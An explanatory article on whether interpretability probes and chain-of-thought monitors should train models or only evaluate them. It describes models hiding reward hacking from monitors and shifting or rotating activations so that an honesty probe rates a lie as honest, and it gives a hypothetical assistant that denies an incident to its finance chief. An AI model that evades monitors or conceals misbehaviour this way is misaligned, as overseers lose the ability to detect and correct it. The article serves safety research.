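# Training on interpretability signals or reserving them for evaluation

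## Internal measures and their two uses

Interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's output by examining the computation inside it. Some of its methods produce a number, such as an estimate of the probability that an answer is dishonest. A developer can use this number in training to help determine how the model changes, or keep it out of training and use it to evaluate the finished model. The choice matters because a measure that has shaped a model may no longer give independent evidence about it.

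### From activations to a score

A large language model splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which computes new lists from the previous ones. The numbers computed along the way are the model's activations. The model converts the last layer's numbers into probabilities for the next token, picks one and repeats the process. Users see only the resulting text, but whoever runs the model can also record its activations. An internal measure is any score computed from these activations rather than from the output alone.

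The simplest internal measure is the linear probe. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, a paper on image recognition. They fitted a separate classifier to each layer of a network and checked how well it could name the object in the picture. In ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, the probe's error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block of layers. The error fell because the network rearranges the information already in the picture until a very simple classifier can use it. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers and required that they never influence the network they measure.

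An honesty probe requires examples already known to be honest or dishonest. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built a set of about 65,000 conversations, each with one truthful and one deceptive reply. In one, the model is the assistant for an entertainment app, and its instructions include a log entry recording that the app has recommended unsuitable material to under-age users. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful reply reports the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

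Cundy and Gleave set aside 5% of the examples for the probe. They ran these through a language model (mostly Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta) and saved the activations of the middle layer at the last token of each reply. Call that list of numbers h. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

s(h) = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

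Here w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Fitting the probe means finding the w and b that bring s(h) close to 1 for deceptive replies and close to 0 for truthful ones. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log s(h) for a deceptive reply and −log(1 − s(h)) for a truthful one, averaged over the examples. Fitting doesn't change the language model's own weights. The developer then picks a threshold and classifies any reply that scores above it as deceptive.

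*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, describes a probe that separated true from false statements with 94% accuracy using layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. The truth of a statement can therefore be readable early in the network even when later layers produce something false, which makes internal measures attractive. But a successful probe shows only that the information is present in a simple form. The model may not act on that information, and the probe may track something that happened to accompany honesty in the examples rather than honesty itself. Cundy and Gleave found that their own detector relied partly on how a reply was phrased.

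Probes also need little extra computation, since the model computes its activations anyway. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes at Google DeepMind that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes roughly matched classifiers made by prompting a full language model, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Unfamiliar input was the weakness, as existing kinds of probe fitted on short prompts did badly on long ones.

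### Counting a detector's mistakes

Two rates describe a detector at a given threshold. The true positive rate is the share of bad cases that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of good cases that it flags. Suppose a detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and it checks 1,000 answers, of which 100 are deceptive. It catches 90 of the deceptive answers, misses 10, and wrongly flags 9 of the 900 honest ones. About 91% of the 99 flagged answers are therefore deceptive.

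That last figure depends heavily on how common deception is. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers are deceptive, the same detector catches 9 and wrongly flags about 10, so more than half of its alarms are false. When misbehaviour is rare, even a low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones.

Moving the threshold trades one kind of mistake for the other. When Cundy and Gleave raised the permitted false positive rate from 0 to 25%, their detector's true positive rate rose from about 35% to 99.8%. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one. Suppose two deceptive answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The deceptive answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scoring would give 0.5, and perfect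 ranking would give 1.0. The AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use, so two detectors with the same AUC can have quite different true positive rates at a false positive rate of 1%.

### How developers train a language model

Training changes a model's weights, the stored numbers that determine what each layer computes. It does this in many small steps, each guided by a gradient, which gives the direction to move each weight to improve the chosen objective. In a long first stage, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Later stages turn this predictor into an assistant, and the disputes about internal measures mostly concern these. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces these later stages.

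In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts with good replies, and training raises the probability the model assigns to those replies. In preference learning, a person or another model compares two replies to the same prompt and marks the better one. The developer can use these choices to train a reward model, a second network that scores any reply, or can train the language model directly on the pairs. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the best-known direct method, widens the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and the rejected reply.

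In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies. A reward model or an automatic test scores each one, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Researchers call the model being trained this way the policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to possible outputs.

Rewards are imperfect, and a policy that chases one too hard can end up with repeated text, sudden changes of language or plain nonsense. As a brake, most developers subtract a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's output probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the same model as it stood before this stage. Lambert writes the result as

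r = r_θ − λ · D_KL(π_RL ‖ π_ref)

where r_θ is the reward model's score, π_RL the policy, π_ref the reference model and λ the strength of the brake. D_KL is the average, over replies that the policy generates, of the logarithm of the policy's probability minus the logarithm of the reference model's. It is zero when the two agree. A reply to which the policy gives a probability of 0.5 and the reference model 0.01 adds a log difference of about 3.9 to that average. The penalty therefore bites hardest where the policy has taken up something that the earlier model would almost never have written.

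Training is on-policy when it uses outputs that the current model generates, and off-policy when the outputs come from elsewhere. Reinforcement learning as described above is on-policy. Standard DPO is off-policy because it trains on replies from earlier or other models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives this as a likely reason why DPO performs slightly worse. But on-policy training is riskier when a measure might have loopholes, because the model can come across a high-scoring kind of reply that nobody put into the data, and training will then reinforce it.

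### Changing the model or judging it

Suppose an honesty probe scores a reply at 0.97, close to certain deception. If the probe is used in training, that score feeds into the loss, the reward or the preference labels, and the model's weights change. If the probe is used for evaluation, the weights stay the same and the score goes to people who make decisions, such as an engineer investigating the reply or a team deciding whether to release the model.

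The decision can also be automatic. Kramár and colleagues tested a two-stage system for screening requests, in which a probe classifies the requests with clearly high or low scores and a full language model classifies the uncertain ones. With about 8% of requests sent to the language model, the system had a lower error rate than the probe alone. Google has since deployed misuse probes of this kind in Gemini, where the score affects how a request is handled but does not change the model.

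Strictly speaking, an internal measure is a held-out check only if the developer uses it neither in training nor to choose between training runs. A team that trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the best probe score is still optimizing for that score, even though it didn't train any version on it.

One argument for using the score in training is that raters who see only the output can be misled. The finance chief in the app example cannot see the log and may well prefer the reassuring denial, in which case training on her ratings will reward the lie. Careful checkers who look at the log cost more, but a probe fitted to a few of their verdicts could extend their judgement to many replies they never see.

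A model's motive is even harder to judge from its output. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. They give the example of a dog that whines at the door and then plays once it is outside. The owner now has a false belief about why the dog whined, but the dog may only have learned that whining opens doors. Likewise, a language model that gives a wrong answer may be mistaken, following a trained reflex or trying to mislead, and its output can be the same in all three cases. A developer who could use the model's activations to distinguish these cases could train against attempts to mislead without punishing honest error.

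The same difficulty makes the score valuable as a check. Human ratings and automatic tests have already shaped the model's behaviour during training, so good behaviour on more tests of that kind is weaker evidence than it looks. A model might also recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. For this reason Smith and colleagues separate strategic deception from faults such as flattery, which a developer can measure in ordinary behaviour and train away. A detector that measures the model's internals and has had no part in its training would be one of the few independent sources of evidence available to developers.

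Both uses depend on correct labels, and Smith and colleagues argue that the field does not yet have enough clear examples of strategic deception to show that any detector works. Many test scenarios involve role-play. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a guard whom the president questions about a security breach. It denied the breach but also described its own posture and gaze, as a fiction writer would. In another, the instructions said that Gemini was Qwen, a rival model. Gemini maintained this so firmly that Smith and colleagues read it as a real change of belief, which would make the claim sincere. A probe fitted to mislabelled cases like these would push training in the wrong direction or give false reassurance before release.

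### Where a reward model resembles a probe

The line between output measures and internal measures is less sharp than the terms suggest. Reward models count as output measures because they score text, but Lambert describes the standard design as a language model with a small linear head on the activations of its last layer. The head computes a weighted sum of those activations at the last token, which is the probe's formula without the sigmoid. Fitting the reward model to preference data also uses a sigmoid, because the predicted probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where r_A and r_B are the head's scores for the two replies.

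Probes still differ from reward models in some ways. Developers commonly train the body of a reward model along with its head, whereas a probe leaves the network beneath it unchanged. Probes also tend to sit in the middle layers. The more important difference is which model's activations produce the score. A reward model is normally a separate network that processes the policy's text, so it never receives the policy's own activations. But some probes work this way too. Cundy and Gleave ran their lie detector on the activations of the original model, not on those of the policy in training. When a probe runs on a frozen earlier copy of the model like this, its score depends only on the policy's text, much as a reward model's does. A blanket rule against training on activations would therefore seem to forbid much ordinary practice. However, the long use of reward models is poor evidence about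 what happens when the score comes from the policy's own middle layers.

Researchers disagree about whether developers should train on internal measures. Opponents expect training to make the measure unreliable, and don't want to lose one of the few checks that training hasn't affected. Others reply that every training signal, including ratings of behaviour, is an imperfect stand-in for what the developer wants, and that only experiments can show whether internal measures are worse.

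## The Goodhart argument against training on internal measures

The worry that training will spoil an internal measure predates most of the experiments that test it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), stated it in 2022 as item 27 of *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in disaster: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Suppose a developer has a detector for unaligned thoughts, meaning thoughts directed at something the developer doesn't want, and trains a model to set it off less often. Yudkowsky argued that this training partly encourages more aligned thoughts and partly encourages unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect.

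In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (March 2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz turned the warning into a rule. He separates an AI's final output X from the method M that produced it and the technique T that people use to analyse M. He wrote that developers may train on X but never on M or T, because they rely on T to detect misbehaviour, and training on it teaches the model to defeat it. He applies the rule broadly, arguing that even closing a loophole in a training task after a monitor reveals it puts pressure on the model, since the loopholes that the monitor misses stay open.

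Researchers now cite the phrase in papers on probes. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025), for instance, proposes using lie-detector scores as a training penalty and warns that the detector may then stop being reliable.

### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz both apply Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when someone relies on it for control. For an internal measure, the argument needs five premises:

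1. The measure is an imperfect guide to what the developer wants.
2. Training searches for states of the model that score well.
3. Some of these states are bad ones that the measure misses.
4. Training reaches them more easily than it reaches real improvement.
5. The damage falls on the tool that the developer would need to notice it.

Present probes are imperfect, as the mistakes of Cundy and Gleave's lie detector showed. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, accepts the argument for language models. His one exception is interpretability so refined that no problematic thought could go undetected, which he calls a long shot.

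How much pressure training puts on an internal measure depends on how the score is used. A score in the loss lets gradients change the activations directly, whereas a score in the reward only reinforces outputs the model already happens to produce. Byrnes hoped that an indirect method like the second might avoid the problem. He describes a brain-like system that stores beliefs and desires separately, with a probe that reads the beliefs and a score that changes only the desires. He argues that compassion works this way, since believing that a distant friend is suffering is enough to trigger a reaction, but the reaction doesn't change the belief. He later added that such a system could still learn to evade the probe. If one deceptive plan triggers the probe and another doesn't, reward won't directly create the undetected plan, but training will make it more common if the system tries it by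 chance. A partial version of the plan may also receive enough reward for training to develop it into the full one.

Any detector with false negatives misses some bad internal states. These states matter to the Goodhart argument only if the model can reach them and still carry out the bad behaviour, which depends on how the detector fails.

### Four ways an honesty probe can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four kinds of failure. They call the true goal G and the measure M, and imagine someone who cannot observe G and so keeps only states where M exceeds a threshold.

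Regressional failure arises because the measure M equals the goal G plus noise, so selecting for M also selects for noise. Suppose a developer samples many replies to each prompt and trains the model on the one the probe rates most honest. If true honesty and the probe's error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, a reply that scores 3 points above the mean is expected to be only 1.5 points above the mean in honesty. Selecting harder still increases honesty, but by half as much as the scores suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this failure as unavoidable for any inexact measure, and by itself it is no reason to stop training.

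Selecting harder on a probe's score can be useless or harmful if the probe occasionally makes very large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the outcome depends on the tails of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur. If one reply in 1,000 gets a mistaken honesty score high enough to beat every normal reply, a developer who picks the highest-scoring of 16 replies will pick one of these overrated replies for about 1.6% of prompts. A developer who picks from 10,000 replies will do so almost every time. The extra selection is useless if the overrated replies are no more honest than the others, and harmful if they tend to be lies. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call these cases weak and strong Goodhart, respectively.

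Extremal failure occurs when selection moves into a region where the old relationship between the measure and its target no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds faster than it was designed for. An honesty probe fitted on one-paragraph replies could fail similarly if training pushed the model towards replies several pages long, since existing probes are already less reliable on text of unfamiliar length.

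In a causal failure, the measure and the goal are correlated, but the intervention changes the measure without acting on what links them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both better and longer, so a reward model may score longer answers higher, and training on its scores then yields longer answers that are no better. In the app example, honest replies might be longer because they describe an incident. A probe fitted on them could respond to length, and training on its score could produce longer denials.

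An adversarial failure requires a second party with a goal of its own. Suppose the app's assistant has acquired the goal of keeping the incident quiet and knows that its developer will use an honesty probe to decide whether to release the assistant. It could then choose replies that both score well and serve its goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* states that its results probably do not capture this effect, because the models of 2022 were too weak for such strategies, and cautions that the results might not hold once models are capable of them.

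A probe can fail in training without any such scheming. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe the cobra effect, named after the story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. The breeders had nothing against the officials and had only found a cheaper way to earn the payment. Manheim and Garrabrant model the agent's goal in such cases as its original goal plus the regulator's metric, and a reward that adds a probe score to the task score has the same form.

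*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that the taxonomy's "adversarial" class is too broad to be very useful, and that Goodhart's law, as first stated, doesn't seem to be about regressional failure. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim treats regressional and extremal failures as mistakes of over-optimisation that people should be able to avoid. If he is right, those failures call for gentler training and better data, and the case for a ban on training on internal measures has to rest on causal and adversarial failures.

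### When honesty is the cheaper option

The premise that bad states are easier to reach than good ones is the most doubtful of the five, because it depends on the task. Suppose that an open lie earns 10 units of task reward and that the developer subtracts 5 units whenever the probe flags a reply. The model can also lie in a way that the probe misses, which costs it 1 unit of task reward, or answer honestly. The outcome then depends on the cost of honesty:

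| Kind of reply | Reward if honesty costs 3 | Reward if honesty costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open lie, flagged | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Lie that the probe misses | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Honest answer | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 |

Training favours evasion when honesty costs 3 and honesty when it costs 0.5, with the same probe and the same penalty. Raising the penalty from 5 to 50 makes open lies much worse but leaves the order of the other two unchanged. It helps only if the probe still catches some of the evasive lies. Say that it flags a share p of them and never flags an honest answer. With a penalty of λ, honesty then earns more on average when

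λ · p > (cost of honesty) − (cost of evasion)

If honesty lowers the training score by 3 and evasion lowers it by 1, a penalty of 5 is enough to favor honesty when the probe catches more than 40% of evasive lies. A penalty of 20 is enough when the probe catches more than 10%.

Neel Nanda, who wrote the paper on deception detectors with Smith and Chughtai, reasons in the same way about gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of a model's weights. He argues that any intervention in training creates pressure for gradient descent to break it, but that gradient descent generally takes the path of least resistance. If breaking the intervention is the only way to do well at the task, the intervention has to be very robust. If a good alternative exists, the intervention only has to be harder to break than the alternative is to adopt, which Nanda considers a much weaker requirement. In the right-hand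 column, a probe that takes just 1 unit to evade is good enough. He therefore expects internal measures to help most where they influence which of several possible lessons a model learns from its training.

How much reward a model loses by being honest can vary from one prompt to the next. A model that knows the answer loses little by giving it truthfully, but a model that cannot solve a programming task may lose the whole reward by admitting it. The same probe and penalty could therefore encourage honesty on easy tasks and evasion on hard ones. *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* (2026), a LessWrong review of the experiments, offers a similar explanation for results that seem to conflict. Training went well where honest behaviour was easy to find, for example when a model only had to state what it knew and otherwise admit ignorance. It went worse where the experimenters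 rewarded the behaviour that the probe detects.

How much a model loses by evading a measure also varies, and some participants in the debate think everything depends on how deep in the model's thinking the measured features lie. A model can hide a superficial feature and work as before, but hiding a feature that its reasoning relies on would damage that reasoning. A model might, for example, resist shutdown because staying switched on helps with almost any goal. Such resistance keeps coming back, and a linear probe is comparatively easy to evade, so training against the probe would probably fail. Training might hold up better if developers used a measure of the deep structure of the model's thinking to steer the model away from an inessential bad habit early on. On this view, developers who train on a probe should be able to explain why the features it reads are harder to change than the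 misbehaviour is to give up. Few have such an explanation, and no established method measures how deep a feature lies.

### What the developer loses

A measure can become uninformative even if the model never learns to evade it. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* compares the process to natural selection: training removes the bad behaviours that the measure detects, further training for capability creates new ones, and after many rounds the bad behaviours that remain are those the measure misses.

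Suppose that each round of training produces 100 bad habits and that the probe can detect 90 of them. If a developer trains those 90 away each time, the model has 100 bad habits after ten rounds, none of which the probe can find. If the developer only monitors the model, it has 1,000, of which the probe finds 900. The first model is clearly better, but it gets a clean score despite its 100 bad habits, whereas the developer could have learned from the 900 detections in the second that something in the training was producing bad habits and needed repair. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* therefore proposes that companies run their evaluations on an earlier version of the model that they have not trained on the tool's output.

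How much is lost also depends on what else the developer can measure. A reader commenting on *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* suggested that training on one probe makes it useless but leaves uncorrelated probes working, so serious problems arise only when a developer has trained on every reliable method. The review allows training on internal measures if uncorrelated ones remain for validation, but acknowledges that correlation between measures is hard to establish. Two probes may share blind spots, or training on only one may degrade both.

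### Behaviour is a stand-in too

Nanda has a second objection, which *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) quotes in its defence of training on imperfect measures. All training puts optimisation pressure on some proxy for the behaviour that developers want. By current convention, this is acceptable for a model's behaviour and bad for the reasoning text that many models write before they answer, while hardly anyone applies such pressure to a model's internals. Nanda sees no fundamental reason to draw the line there. Internals might even be the better proxy for some purposes, such as judging a model's motives.

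*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* adds an argument from experience for training on proxies. The leading methods all train on judgements of whether an output looks good, and they produce models that are helpful and honest in most contexts. The essay also acknowledges that these models have systematic faults, such as overselling unfinished work and playing down its problems. We would expect these faults from training on appearances, so the models' record is mixed evidence for using proxies.

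The alignment researcher John Wentworth, whose position the essay summarises, agrees with Nanda that internal measures are not a special case. But he draws the opposite conclusion and objects to training on human ratings of behaviour as well. He argues that such training solves some problems but also rewards bad behaviour that looks good and makes the remaining problems harder to find.

One reply to Nanda is that, even if behaviour is no better a proxy than an internal measure, developers have to train on behaviour anyway, so internal measures may be the only proxies they can hold back. This is a reason to reserve some internal measures, though not all of them, and its strength depends on how good the reserved measures are. Nanda says he doesn't yet have a lie detector he trusts, and he considers it unsettled whether interpretability is useful as a test at all. If current probes can't support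 a decision to release a model, spoiling one by training on it does little harm today. The harm would be greater if developers went on to train on better tools.

### OpenAI's study of reasoning text

The rule was first based on evidence from text rather than activations. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether another language model could detect reward hacking by reading these steps. The model they studied sometimes made the automatic tests for its coding tasks pass without doing the work. A monitor that read its chain of thought detected this far more accurately than one that saw only its actions. Mowshowitz wrote his essay in response to the paper and reports its findings at length.

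Baker and colleagues then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, so that the model lost reward when its reasoning revealed a hack. Early in training, the model became more capable and hacked no more than a comparison model trained without the monitor. Later in training it still hacked, but its reasoning looked harmless and the monitor no longer detected the hacks. On a simpler task with an obvious loophole, the penalised model hacked less than an unpenalised one but still at a fairly high rate, and the monitor did not flag its hacks. Baker and colleagues recommended against applying strong optimisation pressure directly to the chains of thought of frontier models.

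Mowshowitz describes deceiving the monitor as the model's best solution, but one that is harder to find than avoiding the hack. Behaviour therefore improved under a little pressure, before much more pressure produced concealment. The table in the worked example shows the model's best option in the long run, but a developer who stops early may get the option that the model finds first. No one knows in advance when to stop, and the monitor's score can't be used to decide, because it looks good in both phases.

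Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, thought the main lesson was about training against a static monitor, one that stays the same while the model changes. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed that it was probably better not to optimise against chains of thought, but warned that this was not a complete solution, since a sufficiently capable deceptive model could choose not to write its deception down.

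### Reasoning text and activations

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, treat the chain of thought as an intermediate representation that, like activations, a model learns because it helps to produce the output. Ordinary training does not guarantee that either will contain what a monitor needs. But people can read a chain of thought directly, while they need a tool such as a probe to interpret activations. *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* argues that penalising activations therefore does less harm than penalising the chain of thought, because human auditors were not already relying on activations.

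The review also notes that developers can hold back probes from other layers, or fit a new probe after training. But if a penalty moves some of the reasoning out of the chain of thought and into the activations, no monitor that reads only the text can recover it. The OpenAI result gives little reassurance about probes, though, because the monitor's score affected training only through the reward. A penalty with a gradient path into the activations gives training a more direct way to change what is being measured.

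Later work has weakened the idea that training on outputs alone protects a monitor. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that reasoning can become less revealing even when the monitor used in training never sees it. A model trained to produce safe-looking outputs may generalise and make its reasoning look safe too. And because each token depends on the ones before it, safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking output more likely, so rewarding the output reinforces that reasoning. The paper proposes a remedy for each effect. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, adds two other threats to monitoring. One is much longer reinforcement learning on results alone, which gives a model little incentive to keep its reasoning readable, and the other is new model designs that reason in activations instead of text. Ordinary reinforcement learning can also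 make existing activation probes less accurate, even when the reward includes no probe score, as *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* notes.

Such damage may also be hard to see in an average. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded chains of thought while training several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, and its measure of monitorability had not fallen. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the safety research group Redwood Research, describes how a problem could still have arisen. Suppose a model mentions misaligned goals in a tiny share of its attempts and the grader marks down only those. The model would learn to stop mentioning the goals, but the rest of its reasoning would stay the same, so the average score would not change. OpenAI staff told Redwood they thought this was unlikely.

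More encouraging evidence comes from Anwar and colleagues, who found that training can also repair a chain of thought. They reward reasoning for being informative about the output that follows it, without consulting any monitor. For each prompt x the model writes n pairs of reasoning z and output o, and pair i earns

r_i = (1/|o_i|) · [log π(o_i | x, z_i) − log((1/n) · Σ_k π(o_i | x, z_k))]

where π is the probability that the model gives to an output after the prompt and a piece of reasoning, and |o_i| is the length of the output. Suppose that an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after each of three other samples. The average is 0.35, and the bracket comes to log(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the reasoning made no difference to the output, the bracket would be zero. A model could in principle raise this reward by inventing a private code, so Anwar and colleagues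 also limit how far the output that follows a given piece of reasoning may depart from what the original model would have written.

They tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They had first trained it against a monitor until it hacked 86.3% of a set of programming tasks and the monitor caught only 1.4% of the hacks. After the repair, the model hacked 26.6% of the tasks and the monitor caught 37.4% of those hacks, while the monitor's false positive rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Without the limit on departures, the monitor caught 54.5% of the hacks but also wrongly flagged 20.1% of the honest solutions.

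This is a partial recovery in one small model, and the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining hacks. Anwar and colleagues concede that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to conceal its reasoning selectively. But when they applied the method to models with undamaged reasoning, both activation probes and text monitors became better at predicting unsafe behaviour, even though the training didn't use the probes' scores.

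## Penalties with and without a gradient through the probe

A developer who wants to penalise a high probe score can add it to the loss, which training tries to reduce, or subtract it from the reward in reinforcement learning:

Loss penalty: L = L_task + λ·s(h)

Reward term: R' = R − α·s(h)

Here L_task and R are the loss and the reward without the probe, and λ and α set the strength of the penalty. Only the loss penalty sends a gradient through the probe into the activations h.

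### A penalty in the loss

Suppose that a layer has just two activations, h = (2, 1), and that the probe has weights w = (1, 0) and no constant. The score then depends only on the first activation and equals sigmoid(2), or about 0.88. Its gradient with respect to h is

∂s/∂h = s(h)·(1 − s(h))·w ≈ (0.105, 0)

so the penalty lowers the first activation and leaves the second alone. With λ = 10 and a step of size 1, h moves to about (0.95, 1) and the score falls to 0.72. A real update changes the weights of this layer and the ones before it rather than h itself, but a small step of this kind still lowers the score.

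The effect on the text depends on the later layers. If they use only the second activation, the text stays the same. If they use the sum of the two, which was 3, lowering the first activation changes the text, and the task loss penalizes the change. Training can satisfy both the probe penalty and the task loss by moving h to (−2, 5). The sum is still 3, so the text stays the same, but the score falls to 0.12. If the text was a lie, the model still writes it but the probe now rates it as honest, which is representation-level evasion.

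A real layer has thousands of activations, which leaves far more room for such a move. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a LessWrong essay from March 2026, argues that reward hacking probably involves many parts of a model, whereas a linear probe reads a single direction. Gradient descent can shift the activations along that direction much faster than it can change the large circuits behind the behaviour. Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools for use in training, likewise warns in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* that a model trained by simply passing gradients through a probe will learn to fool it, but says that fairly simple changes to the method have held up in its own tests.

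In the toy example, a loss penalty could work if the later layers needed a high first activation to produce the lie and no other activation could take its place, because the penalty would then have to change the text. Researchers can test this only by training models, as *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* does with probes in supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

### A penalty in the reward

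In reinforcement learning, the model samples a text y in response to a prompt x, and the developer wants to raise the average reward. If π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to y, that average is

J = Σ_y π(y|x)·R'(y)

Treat R'(y) for now as a fixed number attached to each text. Then only the probabilities depend on the model's weights, and the gradient with respect to the weights is

∇J = Σ_y R'(y)·∇π(y|x)

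No computer can sum over all possible texts, so the standard method uses the identity ∇π = π·∇log π to turn the sum into an average over texts that the model samples:

∇J = E_y[R'(y)·∇log π(y|x)] = E_y[(R(y) − α·s(h))·∇log π(y|x)]

The probe score appears only as part of a number that multiplies ∇log π(y|x), the direction in which to change the weights to make y more likely. That number determines how far the weights move and whether they move in that direction or the opposite one, but no gradient passes through the probe.

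Treating R' as fixed leaves something out, though. The activations h also depend on the model's weights, so even for an unchanged text the score can change during training. Taking this into account, the product rule gives a second term:

∇J = E_y[R'(y)·∇log π(y|x)] − α·E_y[∇s(h)]

The second term is the gradient of a loss penalty, averaged over the model's own outputs. Ordinary policy-gradient training computes only the first term, so the two kinds of penalty differ by exactly the second term.

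Suppose that the model writes two texts for the same prompt. Each earns a task reward of 1, and their probe scores are 0.9 and 0.1. With α = 1, their rewards become 0.1 and 0.9. Training methods usually compare each reward with a baseline, often the average for the group, which is 0.5 here. The differences, called advantages, are −0.4 and +0.4, and the update is proportional to

−0.4·∇log π(y₁|x) + 0.4·∇log π(y₂|x)

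The first text becomes less likely and the second more likely. In a toy model that can write only these two texts and starts at 50% for each, one step of size 1 raises the probability of the second to about 60%.

Now suppose both texts score 0.9. Both rewards are 0.1, so both advantages are zero and the reward term has no effect. A loss penalty would still lower both scores by changing the activations. A reward term works only when scores differ between samples, so if a model lies in every sample and the probe flags each lie equally strongly, the penalty doesn't favor any reply over another.

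Taufeeque and colleagues prove the general result in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a study of probe penalties in reinforcement learning. *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* describes the result as an absence of direct pressure on the activations, and notes that the proof applies to policy-gradient methods whose reward is a single number. These methods include every reinforcement learning method now in wide use for language models, but not every possible one.

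### Rotating the activations

Critics of probe rewards doubt that this distinction means much. They argue that the policy is the whole network, including its activations. Since the activations produce each token, and each token helps produce the next activations, they conclude that pressure on the text must also be pressure on the activations.

Defenders answer that a model's activations can change completely while its policy stays the same. The layers of a language model communicate through the residual stream, a running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. Suppose that someone rotates this list, changing every h to Qh, where Q is a rotation matrix. They also multiply every weight matrix that writes to the stream by Q, and every matrix W that reads from it by the reverse rotation, Qᵀ. A reading layer then computes

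W·Qᵀ·Q·h = W·h

which is what it computed before. *SliceGPT (2024)*, a paper on compressing language models, uses this invariance to simplify their weights.

A quarter turn changes the earlier activations from (2, 1) to (−1, 2). A later layer with weights (1, 3) used to compute 1·2 + 3·1 = 5. Its weights are now (−3, 1), so it computes (−3)·(−1) + 1·2 = 5, and the model assigns the same probability to every text as before. But the old probe, with weights (1, 0), now gives sigmoid(−1), or about 0.27, instead of 0.88. A probe with weights (0, 1) would still recover the information about honesty.

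Most models also normalise the stream between layers. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning (2026)* sets out when the rotation still works. The rotation is exact for RMSNorm, which divides the list by a measure of its length, because rotation doesn't change that length. Many models also multiply each normalised number by a learned factor, and the developer must fold these factors into the weights of the reading layers before rotating. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the list's average, which an arbitrary rotation doesn't preserve, so models that use it need a further conversion.

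The rotation explains why the two penalties act differently. If the developer rotates the stream gradually, log π(y|x) stays constant for every text, so the gradient of log π has no component in the direction of the rotation. A reward term multiplies this gradient by a number, so it has no component in that direction either. But the probe score changes as the stream rotates, so a loss penalty can lower it without affecting task performance.

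*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports that some coordinates of the residual stream are more likely to encode information than a random direction, which would not be expected if the coordinates were interchangeable. The paper provisionally attributes this to Adam, a common optimiser that rescales the update separately for each dimension. Because of this rescaling, a training step can change the direction of the activations somewhat even when the gradient alone would not. However, nothing in the reward term steers this change towards lower probe scores.

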